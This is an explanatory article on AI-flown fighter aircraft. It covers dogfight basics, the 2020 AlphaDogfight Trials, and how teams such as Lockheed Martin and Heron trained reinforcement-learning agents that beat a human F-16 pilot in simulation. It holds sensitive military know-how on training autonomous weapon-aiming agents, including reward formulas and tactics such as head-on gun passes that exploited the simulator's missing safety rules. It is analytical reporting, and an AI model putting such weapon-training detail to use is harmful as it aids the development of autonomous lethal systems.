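# AI-flown fighter aircraft from the AlphaDogfight Trials to the X-62A VISTA: what was tested and whether it is a new form of weapon autonomy

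## What is a dogfight, and what does it take to automate one?

An AI-flown fighter is a combat aircraft manoeuvred by a trained computer program instead of a pilot. Public attention to the idea dates mostly from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, opened in 2019. Eight teams wrote software for dogfighting, which is close manoeuvring combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. In August 2020 the winning program beat an F-16 pilot 5-0 in a simulator. DARPA's larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), then gave learned software control of a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off.

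Aiming a fighter's gun means pointing the whole aircraft, so software that flies a dogfight well also does most of the aiming. That is why these tests come up in arguments about autonomous weapons as well as aviation.

### How a dogfight goes

US Navy student pilots learn dogfighting from CNATRA's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016), the air training command's textbook for the T-45 jet trainer. The US Air Force covered it for F-16 pilots in *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* (1996). Both manuals begin with geometry. Range is the distance between the aircraft. Aspect angle is the attacker's position measured from the target's tail, regardless of the attacker's heading, and angle-off is the difference between the two headings. Both angles are zero when the attacker is directly behind the target on the same heading, and 180 degrees when the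 two aircraft meet nose to nose. The 3/9 line runs through an aircraft's wingtips, from three o'clock to nine o'clock. Whoever is behind the other's 3/9 line has the advantage.

When neither pilot has surprised the other, the fight starts at the merge, the moment the two aircraft first pass close by each other. If each then turns across the other's tail, they chase each other in the same direction around two separate circles, and the aircraft that turns through more degrees per second gradually gains. Pilots call this a two-circle fight. If one aircraft instead reverses its turn towards the other, they meet again nose to nose around a single circle, and a tighter turning radius matters more. This is a one-circle fight.

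An attacker who has got behind an opponent still has to stay there. Pointing ahead of the target (lead pursuit) closes the distance fast and is necessary for a gun shot. Pointing behind it (lag pursuit) gives up some closing speed to control the angles. An attacker who holds lead too long overshoots, crossing the defender's flight path and possibly ending up in front. The attacker therefore aims for the control zone, a cone that CNATRA puts 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender, 20 degrees wide at its near end and 40 at its far end. If the attacker arrives there with range, angles and closing speed under control, the defender can do nothing to remove the advantage.

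Getting into position is hard because turning uses up energy. A tight turn slows the aircraft, and a slow aircraft turns badly, so pilots trade speed and height for position throughout the fight. Gravity also affects turning. A pilot who pulls a steady 4 g through a loop gets only 3 g of useful turn at the bottom, where gravity opposes the turn, and 5 g at the top, where gravity helps it. Even a skilled pilot cannot turn more tightly than the aircraft allows. The T-45 textbook uses an average turning radius of 3,000 feet at full effort, and an opponent who gets inside that circle is safe for the moment because the aircraft cannot turn any tighter. Delay helps the defender, who in the F-16 manual's standard attack gains another 15 to 20 degrees of angle for every second the attacker takes to reach the defender's turn circle.

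In training, instructors choose who begins with the advantage. In an offensive start, the student begins behind the other aircraft, typically by 6,000 or 9,000 feet, and in a defensive start the student begins the same distance in front. In a neutral start, which the Navy calls high-aspect, the two aircraft meet head-on and neither has an advantage. All five fights between software and a pilot in 2020 had neutral starts, so how each side handled the merge mattered a great deal.

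What counts as a good position depends on the weapon. A heat-seeking missile steers itself after launch, so the shooter needs only to be within the missile's limits of range and angle, with the target in view through the head-up display. The defender responds with decoy flares and a hard turn. Using the gun takes much more precision. The shooter has to match the plane in which the target is moving, judge the range and fire ahead of it. CNATRA has students squeeze the trigger early, allowing a third of a second each for their own reaction, the gun's spin-up and the flight of the bullets. In Navy training, one cumulative second with the aiming mark on the target counts as a kill, as do two good snap shots at a target crossing the sights.

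A weapon engagement zone is the region in which a weapon can hit its target. The organisers of the 2020 contest modelled the gun only as such a zone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a cone with a two-degree opening, 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. An opponent inside the cone lost health without anyone having to pull a trigger, and lost it faster at short range.

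Two safety rules from real training fights matter for the AI tests that came later. The first is the hard deck, a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground. Navy students fight at least 10,000 feet above the terrain, while the 2020 simulator set the deck at 1,000 feet, and a fighter that went below it lost. The second limits gun attacks. The Navy bans them from within 45 degrees of the target's nose, and pilots must break off any gun attack 1,000 feet from the target. According to CNATRA, rules like these grew partly out of serious and sometimes tragic mistakes. A simulator doesn't carry those risks, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that forward gun attacks were the key to the winning team's success in 2020.

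CNATRA teaches dogfighting even though missiles reach far beyond sight, partly because American crews over Vietnam often could not use their long-range missiles and had to fight close in. Jamming, restrictive rules of engagement or a wrongly set switch could force pilots to do so again. CNATRA's introduction also claims that pilots have fought and won most air battles within sight, which is hard to square with its praise for the "amazing successes" of current long-range missiles. The case for teaching the dogfight first is stronger, because it forces a student to handle the aircraft at its limits while making tactical decisions. The F-16 course therefore starts with close combat before moving to beyond-visual-range combat, in which pilots find the opponent with sensors and attack with missiles. DARPA followed the same order. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry for the contest,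 explain that ACE began with the dogfight because pilots must master its manoeuvres before they go on to missions such as escort or attacking air defences.

### Handing the controls to software

The F-16 is a convenient aircraft to automate because its pilot already flies it through a computer. Its designers made the airframe less stable so that it would be more manoeuvrable. It does not steady itself after a disturbance, so a flight control system has to do this by moving the control surfaces. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the saying that an F-16 pilot does not fly the aircraft directly but sends this system a "request". Software can send the same requests. In ACE, it operated the equivalent of the stick, rudder and throttle, and the flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the surfaces. Search, a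 US Air Force test pilot, adds that software would be unlikely to succeed if it tried to move the surfaces directly.

Aircraft have flown under automatic control for a long time. The Sperry Corporation built the first aircraft autopilot in 1912. A later F-16 system, known as Death Claw, flew automatic gun runs. Search gives it as an example of classical control, which continually corrects the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing. Death Claw had some success against ground targets but was of no practical use against other aircraft. Machine learning took longer to reach flight. According to AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, high risk and the lack of independent control had historically prevented its use in the air.

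A controller can hold a heading or track an aiming point, but something else must choose that heading or point. In machine learning, the software that observes the fight and issues the commands is called the agent. In the 2020 simulator, an agent received state information (the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft) and issued new commands 50 times per simulated second. An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to commands. In these projects the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

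Reinforcement learning sets those values by trial and error. The agent tries commands in a simulator, which returns a number called the reward, positive for good results and negative for bad ones. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole fight, so it has to credit a good turn just after the merge even though that turn may earn nothing for half a minute. This trial and error is practical because the simulator runs much faster than real time.

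No one has to write down the manoeuvres or supply examples of correct ones, but people still decide what the agent observes, which commands it can give, how the simulated aircraft behaves and what earns reward. If they make a mistake in any of these, the agent can learn a tactic that depends on it.

### Automation before 2019

Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, treated pursuit as a game in 1951. One player tries to catch the other, and each can move only in certain ways. A solution gives each side's best steering against the best play of its opponent. People had to supply an exact definition of capture and the equations of motion for both craft, and the equations had to be simple. Pope and colleagues note that many later methods built on game theory and optimisation also simplified the algorithm or the simulated world to get an approximate answer in reasonable time. The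 rule-based programs of the 1980s instead needed people to supply an expert's response to each situation. DeMay and colleagues describe much the same approach in some opponents that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote for the AlphaDogfight Trials. If the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off, one rule sent the aircraft straight at it at full speed. A more elaborate agent could brake sharply when it detected an opponent closing from behind, to make the opponent overshoot. Such rules are easy to read and check, but they cover only the situations their author thought of.

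*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest, Cohen and four co-authors, 2016) presented ALPHA, a system that combined written rules with learning. Its rules used graded categories such as "far away" or "very threatening". People laid out the tree of decisions, with branches for tasks such as tactics, firing and evasion, added lessons from fighter pilots and wrote the formula that scored each fight. An evolutionary search then tuned the categories, rules and thresholds by breeding successive versions and keeping what scored well. ALPHA was tested in simulated missile engagements beyond visual range, although accounts often say that it beat an experienced pilot in a dogfight. Four ALPHA aircraft fought two opponents that had longer-range missiles and, unlike ALPHA, support from a radar aircraft. The human expert was Gene Lee, a retired colonel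 and air battle manager who had taught adversary tactics and flown in fighters. In repeated attempts he scored no kills and was shot down every time. Lee had also helped to develop ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper, which called its results preliminary. They are decent evidence that tuned rules could trouble an expert in a simulated missile fight, but almost no evidence about close manoeuvring.

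### From 2019 to 2026

- September 2019 to August 2020: the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran with APL to find out whether software could learn to dogfight in simulation, and so to reduce the risk of starting ACE. The final took place on 18–20 August 2020.
- 2021: ACE, meant to build trust in combat autonomy, moves towards real aircraft. In April Johns Hopkins APL set out a path from simulation through subscale aircraft to L-39 jet trainers, which were to fly against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024.
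- 2021 to 2022: the US Air Force redesignates its VISTA test aircraft, an F-16 built to imitate the handling of other aircraft, as the X-62A and upgrades it so that outside software can fly it.
- 2023 to 2024: the X-62A fights a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE* page calls these the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range.
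- 2024 to 2028: Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's plan for more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. In May 2024 it expected the first to be operating by 2028.
- 2025 onwards: two programmes that Search expected to build on ACE. DARPA's AI Reinforcements (AIR) is for fights among several aircraft with incomplete and uncertain information. The Air Force's VENOM is for turning F-16s in their normal operational fit into test aircraft, so that agents can work from real sensors.

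The agents in the 2020 contest and in ACE received their opponent's position as data, so they did not have to find it. What did the tests show about software's ability to fight, given that limit? And is a fighter flown by a learned policy a new kind of weapon autonomy, or an older kind in a much more agile machine?

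## How does reinforcement learning teach an agent to dogfight?

A learned agent gets some of its tactics from the people who built it and develops others in training. PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), Lockheed Martin's entry, finished second in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It is the best agent for telling the two kinds of tactics apart, because Pope and colleagues published its reward formulas, training schedule and test scores.

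### The simulated fight

APL gave all eight teams the same simulator, built on JSBSim, an open-source flight model that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. APL extended JSBSim so that two F-16s could fight each other. The agents received state information with no sensor noise. Fifty times a second, each agent sent four numbers, three for the stick and rudder and one for the throttle.

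An aircraft caught in its opponent's weapon engagement zone lost health at a rate that depended only on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Full health was 1. An opponent in the cone lost 0.8 a second at 1,000 feet, so a kill took 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet it lost 0.2 a second, so a kill took 5 seconds. If neither aircraft had lost within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

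The simulator's own reward counted only damage, so an agent that can't yet fly almost always receives zero. Researchers call a reward like this sparse. The cone reaches only one degree to each side of the nose, so at 1,000 feet it is about 35 feet across, and a nose pointing in a random direction would cover the opponent roughly once in 13,000 tries. An agent that never scores can't learn which of its commands were better than others.

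Delayed rewards add to the difficulty. Training gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones, using a discount factor that Lockheed set at 0.99. If the factor applies at each step, as is usual, then at 50 steps a second a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. A kill half a minute after the merge would count for practically nothing when the agent makes its first turn, so the agent needs a reward for the turn itself.

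### Rewards for getting into position

Lockheed used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards that the designers choose. Its engineers wrote eight reward terms with advice from fighter pilots. One rewarded the agent for keeping the opponent within a degree of its nose at a useful range, and another penalised it for being in the opponent's sights. Others rewarded closing in from behind or penalised getting so close that an overshoot was likely. The altitude penalty began at about 1,300 feet, leaving a 300-foot margin above the real hard deck.

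The remaining reward terms used the aspect angle and the track angle. The track angle is measured from the agent's nose to the opponent, so it is zero when the agent points straight at its target. These terms let an agent earn slightly more reward for turning the right way long before it had a shot.

### The learning algorithm

Lockheed used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two main parts. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given command in a given situation. The algorithm looks for the policy π* with the highest total in this formula:

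π* = arg max over π of Σₜ E[ rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

- π(· | sₜ) is the policy's output in state sₜ, the situation at step t. It is a set of probabilities over possible commands, and the agent draws one command from it.
- rₜ is the reward at that step, here the sum of the shaped terms.
- H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is low when the policy nearly always gives the same command, and high when it gives many commands about equally often.
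- α, the temperature, sets how much that variety counts relative to reward.
- E takes the average over the situations and commands that the policy produces, and Σ adds up the steps of the fight.

The entropy term keeps the agent exploring, because training could otherwise settle on the first manoeuvre that earned any reward. The policy commits to one command where that command clearly earns more, and keeps trying several elsewhere. Pope and colleagues leave the discount factor out of the formula for simplicity, but they used it in training.

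Training repeated a cycle:

1. Copies of the policy flew in 21 simulators at once and stored each step in a memory that held five million of them.
2. The critic took 256 stored steps at a time and compared its estimate with a target, made up of the reward the agent had actually received plus the discounted value of what came next. It then adjusted itself to shrink the squared difference. Lockheed let the real rewards run on for up to half a second of flight before the estimate took over, which often speeds up learning.
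3. The actor shifted probability towards the commands that the critic rated highly, while the entropy term kept it from becoming too certain.

The memory let Lockheed train on each simulated step many times. This mattered because JSBSim takes a lot of computing, and the processors running it limited the speed of training.

### Three specialists and a selector

Lockheed trained three policies to fly the aircraft. All three had the same observations and the same kind of network, a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, but their rewards and the starting conditions of their training fights differed.

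| Policy | What the reward favoured | Starting positions | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent at a controlled closing speed, then shooting | A wide spread, half of them random | Works for lasting position |
| Aggressive shooter | Hits from any side, worth up to twice as much at close range | One aircraft already in the other's gun cone | Takes the most damaging shots and leaves itself open to a counter |
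| Conservative shooter | Hits from any side, worth the same at any useful range | One aircraft already in the other's gun cone | Holds a scoring position, and evades distant shots as hard as close ones |

The reward formulas explain why the control-zone policy tried to get behind its opponent and the shooter policies did not. One term in the control-zone policy's reward combined the track angle and the aspect angle. It gave an agent about 1 for pointing at its opponent from directly behind, but about −1 for pointing just as accurately when the two met nose to nose. The policy therefore learned to treat head-on meetings as bad.

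For the shooters, Lockheed replaced that term with a penalty on the track angle alone, equal to −(track angle / 180) raised to the power 4/9. The penalty is zero whenever the nose is on the opponent, whichever way the opponent is flying. Only the penalty for being in the opponent's sights still discouraged a head-on pass, and at middle distances the reward for hitting cancelled it out. The shooters therefore learned to attack from every side, including with forward-quarter gun attacks, in which the opponent approaches head-on or nearly so. The exponent also strongly rewarded accurate aiming over the last few degrees. Narrowing the track angle from 18 degrees to 1.8 raised an agent's reward by about 0.23 per step, compared with 0.09 for a penalty proportional to the angle.

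Fights that began with one aircraft in the other's cone often ended almost at once, sometimes after a single step. Lockheed multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when training the shooters, to give them more experience of gun fighting.

A fourth network, the policy selector, chose which of the three flew the aircraft. It chose ten times a second, and the chosen policy gave five commands before the next choice. Lockheed froze the specialists before training the selector, because learning to choose among policies that are still changing is much harder. The selector was rewarded mainly for hitting and not being hit, which was close to the simulator's own scoring, with a smaller penalty on the track angle. It also needed the altitude penalty, because a bad sequence of switches could take the aircraft too low even though each specialist had learned to avoid this. The selector could look further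 ahead than the specialists because, with the same discount factor at only ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps more than a third of its value.

Each of Lockheed's specialist policies could fight a whole fight alone, whereas in many layered systems each lower policy handles one part of a task. The selector's job was to match the policy to the opponent and the moment. Pope and colleagues found that the selector won at least as often as the best single specialist against every opponent, and much more often against many of them. It used the three policies in quite different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself.

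### Opponents, time and computers

An agent that trains against one opponent learns to beat that opponent in particular, so Lockheed trained its agent, PHANG-MAN, against thirty opponents as well as against itself. Training began with easy scripted aircraft. Once PHANG-MAN was winning more often than it lost, Lockheed added earlier versions of it, individual specialists and imitations of rival teams' agents. After 100 fights against each opponent, PHANG-MAN met those it had recently found difficult more often. Each opponent got at most 11.7 per cent of the fights and at least 0.2 per cent, so PHANG-MAN kept meeting opponents it already beat.

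Training ran on one rented Amazon server with 64 processors, eight graphics processors (GPUs) and 488 gibibytes of memory. A specialist took up to a month to reach its best performance, and a selector up to a week.

### Did the agent improve?

Lockheed built thirteen versions of the full agent and tested each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The agent flew each of 50 starting situations from both sides. The opponents were the first version of PHANG-MAN and the two shooters flying alone, which Lockheed picked because they resembled earlier versions of its rivals' agents. Each version's score was its total wins minus losses against the three opponents, with a maximum of 300.

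| Version | Main features | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two specialists | 157 | 105 | 52 |
| 6 | Two specialists, with a retrained control-zone policy | 169 | 74 | 95 |
| 7 | All three specialists and a new selector reward | 181 | 70 | 111 |
| 9a | Rounded inputs and outputs in every network | 185 | 69 | 116 |
| 9b, entered in the final | As 9a, with one more day of training | 191 | 57 | 134 |
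| 10 | Selector rewarded for gun hits alone | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| 11b | Track-angle and altitude terms restored | 184 | 58 | 126 |

Most of the rise from 52 to 134 came from losing less often. Version 10 scored far below the versions just before and after it, which is some evidence that reward shaping mattered even at the selector's level, although Lockheed also changed the mix of starting positions for version 11. Small differences in score mean little, since versions 9a and 9b were the same design a day apart and their scores differ by 18. Lockheed also chose its entry because it scored highest on these same fights, which tends to overstate the winner's ability.

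The first version was also one of the opponents, and its record of 58 wins and 18 losses against itself looks odd, because flying every situation from both sides should give about the same number of each. Pope and colleagues don't explain this. The score still rises from 12 to 85 if those fights are left out of both totals.

### Rounding errors that decided fights

When Lockheed moved its agent to a computer with a different type of GPU, the agent lost some fights it had previously won and won some it had lost. The engineers ran the same network with the same inputs and software packages on both GPUs, and the outputs differed by about one millionth. Because the agent issued 50 commands a second and each one affected the next situation, that small difference could grow until the aircraft flew a different path. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors round numbers differently, but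 had not confirmed it.

To remedy this, they retrained every policy with its inputs cut to six decimal places and its commands to two, so that a tiny discrepancy would usually disappear before it reached the controls. Strictly speaking, a network's test results therefore apply only to the processor it ran on. A discrepancy of a millionth is also small compared with the differences an agent meets when it moves from the simulator to a real aircraft.

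### What the rewards taught by accident

Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. PHANG-MAN scored slightly more shots, but from further away, so each did less damage. It also tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking head-on.

Pope and colleagues blame the tenfold health, because an agent that has learned to expect long fights has less reason to finish one quickly. They add that PHANG-MAN could not observe its opponent's health and received no extra reward when a kill was nearly complete, so it lost fights it had almost won.

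Their published formulas point to a more direct cause. As the range closes, the reward for hitting the opponent falls to half at 1,000 feet and to about 2 per cent at 800, although the simulator's damage keeps rising until 500. The penalty for being hit stays near its full size throughout. When two aircraft pointed at each other at 1,500 feet, the selector received a reward of 5 and a penalty of 5, which cancelled out. At 800 feet the reward was about 0.1 and the penalty was still 5, so the formulas favoured breaking off the attack.

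### Learning without shaped rewards

Accidents like this are the main reason APL avoided reward shaping in its own best agent, AlphaMav0. DeMay and colleagues argue that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend, and that shaping limits what an agent can discover because the designers have already specified part of the solution.

APL trained its agent through self-play in a system called the Coliseum. The newest agent fights stored copies of its earlier selves, and when it wins often enough, the system saves a frozen copy of it as another opponent. More skilled opponents come up more often. Skill is measured with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player's rating rises or falls after each result by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. The stored copies also help keep the agent from forgetting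 how to beat older tactics, which could happen if it fought only its current self.

APL dealt with the sparse reward by changing the task instead of shaping the reward. Training started with an easier version of the fight, and each time the agent reached the required win rate, the task moved a step closer to the real one. People still have to design the sequence of tasks, but a bad choice affects the path of training more than the final goal. DeMay and colleagues did not measure the two approaches against each other, so their case against shaping rests on argument and on accidents others have had with it.

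Aurora Flight Sciences, the Boeing subsidiary that also reached the last four, combined hand-written rewards with a master policy over several specialists (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021, *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*). In its first training fights, the agent started directly behind its opponent. Later fights had offensive, neutral and defensive starts, and in the hardest ones the agent started directly in front of the opponent's nose.

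### Heron's league

In interviews, Heron's staff outlined how they trained their winning agent, Falco, but did not give the formulas. According to vice president Brett Darcey in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron also began with soft actor-critic. Its agents stopped improving, and after many experiments the team blamed the algorithm. Around February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO learns from fights that the current policy has just flown and limits how much each update can change that policy. The limit makes training steadier, but PPO needs more simulated flight because old experience soon becomes useless.

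Darcey said the agent Heron entered had 31 years of flight time, from about five weeks of training and four billion steps. He thought a step was a tenth of a second, but four billion of those come to only about 13 years, so at least one of these figures is imprecise. Each step is a moment within a fight. Aviation Week's *DARPA* refers to "billions of dogfights", but that many could not fit into 31 years.

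Lockheed divided the work among four networks, but Darcey told Janes that Heron's agent, Falco, learned everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics. It trained in a league, which Darcey compared with the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Heron's league held 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that this variety made Falco robust against any opponent it met. Heron used no model to predict where either aircraft would go next, and Bell said this let the team start training on the first day, without the risk of learning from a bad model.

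The basic reward depended on the track angle and the distance to the target, plus what Darcey called "some other things built off of that". He stressed that Heron never told its agents to shoot at the merge. He said they all became so good at conventional manoeuvring that many fights ended in draws, and the agents that had found the head-on shot rose to the top of the league.

That probably explains how the tactic spread, but the designers' choices still allowed it. A reward based on track angle and distance is as high for a head-on shot as for one from behind, as it was for Lockheed's shooters. The simulator also left out the training rules that stop pilots from trying such shots. Two teams with quite different methods arrived at forward-quarter gun attacks, which suggests that the rules of the simulated fight made them a good tactic.

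Falco's willingness to take risks also depended on numbers people had chosen. Bell told Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, and that it would attack if it had a 51 per cent chance of a kill at the merge. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an attack with probability p of success has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one half. If a loss scored −9, the agent would need a chance of success above 90 per cent. Bell said Heron could increase the weight on safety, which might make human pilots more comfortable with the agent.

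Heron also had Falco change its commands only about ten times a second, and Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that most competitors seemed to use fifty. Since Falco couldn't correct itself as often, it had to choose a flight path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds. Bell credits the resulting smoothness for much of Falco's accuracy.

In earlier trials, Heron's agents flew into the hard deck in almost half of the fights in which they were defending, so the team made avoiding the deck its priority for the final.

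### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer air-combat papers apply the main methods of 2020 to larger problems. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) again trained three specialists, for engaging, attacking and defending, under a commander network that picks among them. The fights are three against three, with F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks, and the specialists learn one against one before the commander learns to coordinate them. The agent also gives the command to fire, with a small penalty for each shot. A kill earns between 1 and 10 points, with the most for an attack from behind, so forward-quarter gun attacks earn few. They adapted their update rule from Simple Policy Optimization, a recent alternative to PPO. PPO stops learning from a sample once the policy has moved too far on it, while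 the newer rule keeps every sample and applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves further. Aiming is much easier than in 2020, because the gun reaches 3.5 kilometres across an angle of 8 degrees, with an 80 per cent chance of a kill at each hundredth of a second.

Other researchers want the specialists to emerge from training. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control a simulated F-16's weapons and defensive systems as well as its flight. The agent first decides whether to use a weapon or defensive system. A network then condenses that decision and the last few moments of flight into a short code and matches it to the nearest entry in a learned list of tactical modes. That mode guides the manoeuvre that follows. The modes serve some of the same purpose as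 Lockheed's three hand-designed policies, but nobody has to write a reward for each one. Jung and colleagues report that their method beat standard ways of combining decisions about using these systems with continuous control.

Reward shaping is still common because learning from the result alone is slow and unstable. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory and deducts 1,000 for a defeat, but adds continuous rewards for a good angle and distance and a penalty when a missile is approaching. The choice of opponents also remains a concern. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of small drones chasing each other in simulation, reports that training against only the latest opponent made strategies collapse. Drawing opponents from a store of past versions fixed this, and the researchers then favoured the versions that the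 agent lost to most often, much as Lockheed had done.

The best recent evidence against shaping comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded agents for winning races against each other. These agents beat others that had trained alone on a reward for progress along the course, especially when there were obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably to real drones. They also learned to overtake and block without being rewarded for either. This method may suit races better than gun fights, though, because one of two unskilled racers can still win, while two untrained agents with a two-degree gun cone will usually run out of time before either wins.

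## What did the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 show?

Heron beat a human pilot 5-0 at the end of a contest that had lasted almost a year. DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people. Their entries ranged from rule-based systems to agents that learned everything in training, according to Pope and colleagues.

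### The trials and the scores

In the first trial, in November 2019, the agents flew simulated F-15s against opponents that APL had written, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*, Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed ACE for DARPA, recalls that many of them hit the ground or flew off without regard to the opponent. By the second trial, in January 2020, the teams had switched to the F-16 and their agents were flying manoeuvres that looked like dogfighting. The pandemic then delayed the final. Meanwhile, APL held an online scrimmage in May in which the teams' agents fought each other.

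The final ran from 18 to 20 August. On the first day the teams faced five APL opponents, the simplest of which flew straight and level like a cruise missile. On the second day every team met every other in sets of 20 fights, with offensive, neutral and defensive starts. The top four advanced to a knockout on the third day, which also had 20 fights per match but only neutral starts.

| Match | Fights | Score |
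|---|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 20 | 13-2 |
| Semi-final: Heron v Aurora | 20 | 17-2 |
| Final: Heron v Lockheed Martin | 20 | 16-4 |
| Heron v the pilot "Banger" | 5 | 5-0 |
| Lockheed Martin v a weapons-school graduate | 5 | 5-0 |

The kills in the semi-final scores don't add up to 20, presumably because the other fights ended in draws or crashes. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, and that Heron had 213 kills and 16 losses in total against other agents.

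Banger, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, was a strong opponent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as an operational pilot in the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He had recently graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's most advanced school for fighter tactics.

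Pope and colleagues say that Lockheed's agent, which had lost the final to Heron, also beat a graduate of the same course 5-0. They don't name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. The agent won by shooting from head-on and from the side, and by exploiting mistakes that let it into the control zone behind the pilot. Press coverage mostly left out this match.

### How Heron won

Heron's agent, Falco, turned towards its opponent as soon as a fight began, flew straight at it with its gun aimed, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it sometimes passed within 100 feet of the other aircraft. Most of the fights against Banger ended quickly in these forward-quarter gun attacks. Banger flew roughly as F-16 pilots learn to, trying to get behind the opponent.

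One pass usually didn't settle a fight because of how the scoring rules calculated damage. Under APL's formula, an aircraft that keeps its nose on an oncoming opponent from 3,000 feet to 500 removes a fraction of full health equal to 1,250 divided by the closing speed in feet per second. Two aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour each close at about 1,470 feet per second, so a perfect pass removes about 85 per cent of the opponent's health, and the winner needs another pass or a slower one. This fits the count in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, in which the commander credited Falco with 15 valid shots in the five fights and Banger with none. Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, gives the result as 15-0, which looks like this count of shots rather than of fights.

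A head-on pass is also risky, because an opponent who aims equally well does equal damage. Falco beat Lockheed's agent by aiming slightly more accurately. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that both aircraft would be nose-on and doing damage, but that Falco gained in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's nose drifted out of line. Lockheed's agent was usually shot down in this first exchange, and Falco often came out of it with little health left. When Lockheed's agent survived, Pope and colleagues say, it could generally gain the better position and keep it. Heron therefore beat its closest rival through a few seconds of better aim, and Falco may well have been the weaker of the two in the manoeuvring that followed.

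Banger could not counter the opening attack. He told viewers between rounds that "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). When he tried to dodge the oncoming aircraft, Falco got behind him more easily than a human pilot could have.

Banger lasted longer in each successive round. In the fifth, he stopped trying to fight at the merge and turned hard away, out of the plane of Falco's turn, which made him harder to line up. He then took the fight down to the hard deck. Bell thought he was trying to exploit a weakness of Heron's earlier agents, which had often flown into the deck when defending. Falco stayed above the deck. After a long two-circle fight at 9 g, Banger lost again without scoring a hit.

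### Was the agent better than a human pilot?

Falco beat Banger under the simulator's rules. Whether it would beat good pilots in real aircraft depends on what those rules left out, and not all of the omissions favoured the agent.

Falco received perfect state information, and its accuracy depended heavily on this. At 1,000 feet the edge of the gun cone is about 17 feet from the centre line, so an agent that was 20 feet wrong about its opponent's position could point where it intended and still miss. APL tried to give the human pilot comparable information through a headset display, developed with current and former pilots, that showed range, closing speed, relative altitude and the target's aspect. When the opponent was out of view, an icon pointed towards it, and a red flash warned the pilot that he was taking hits.

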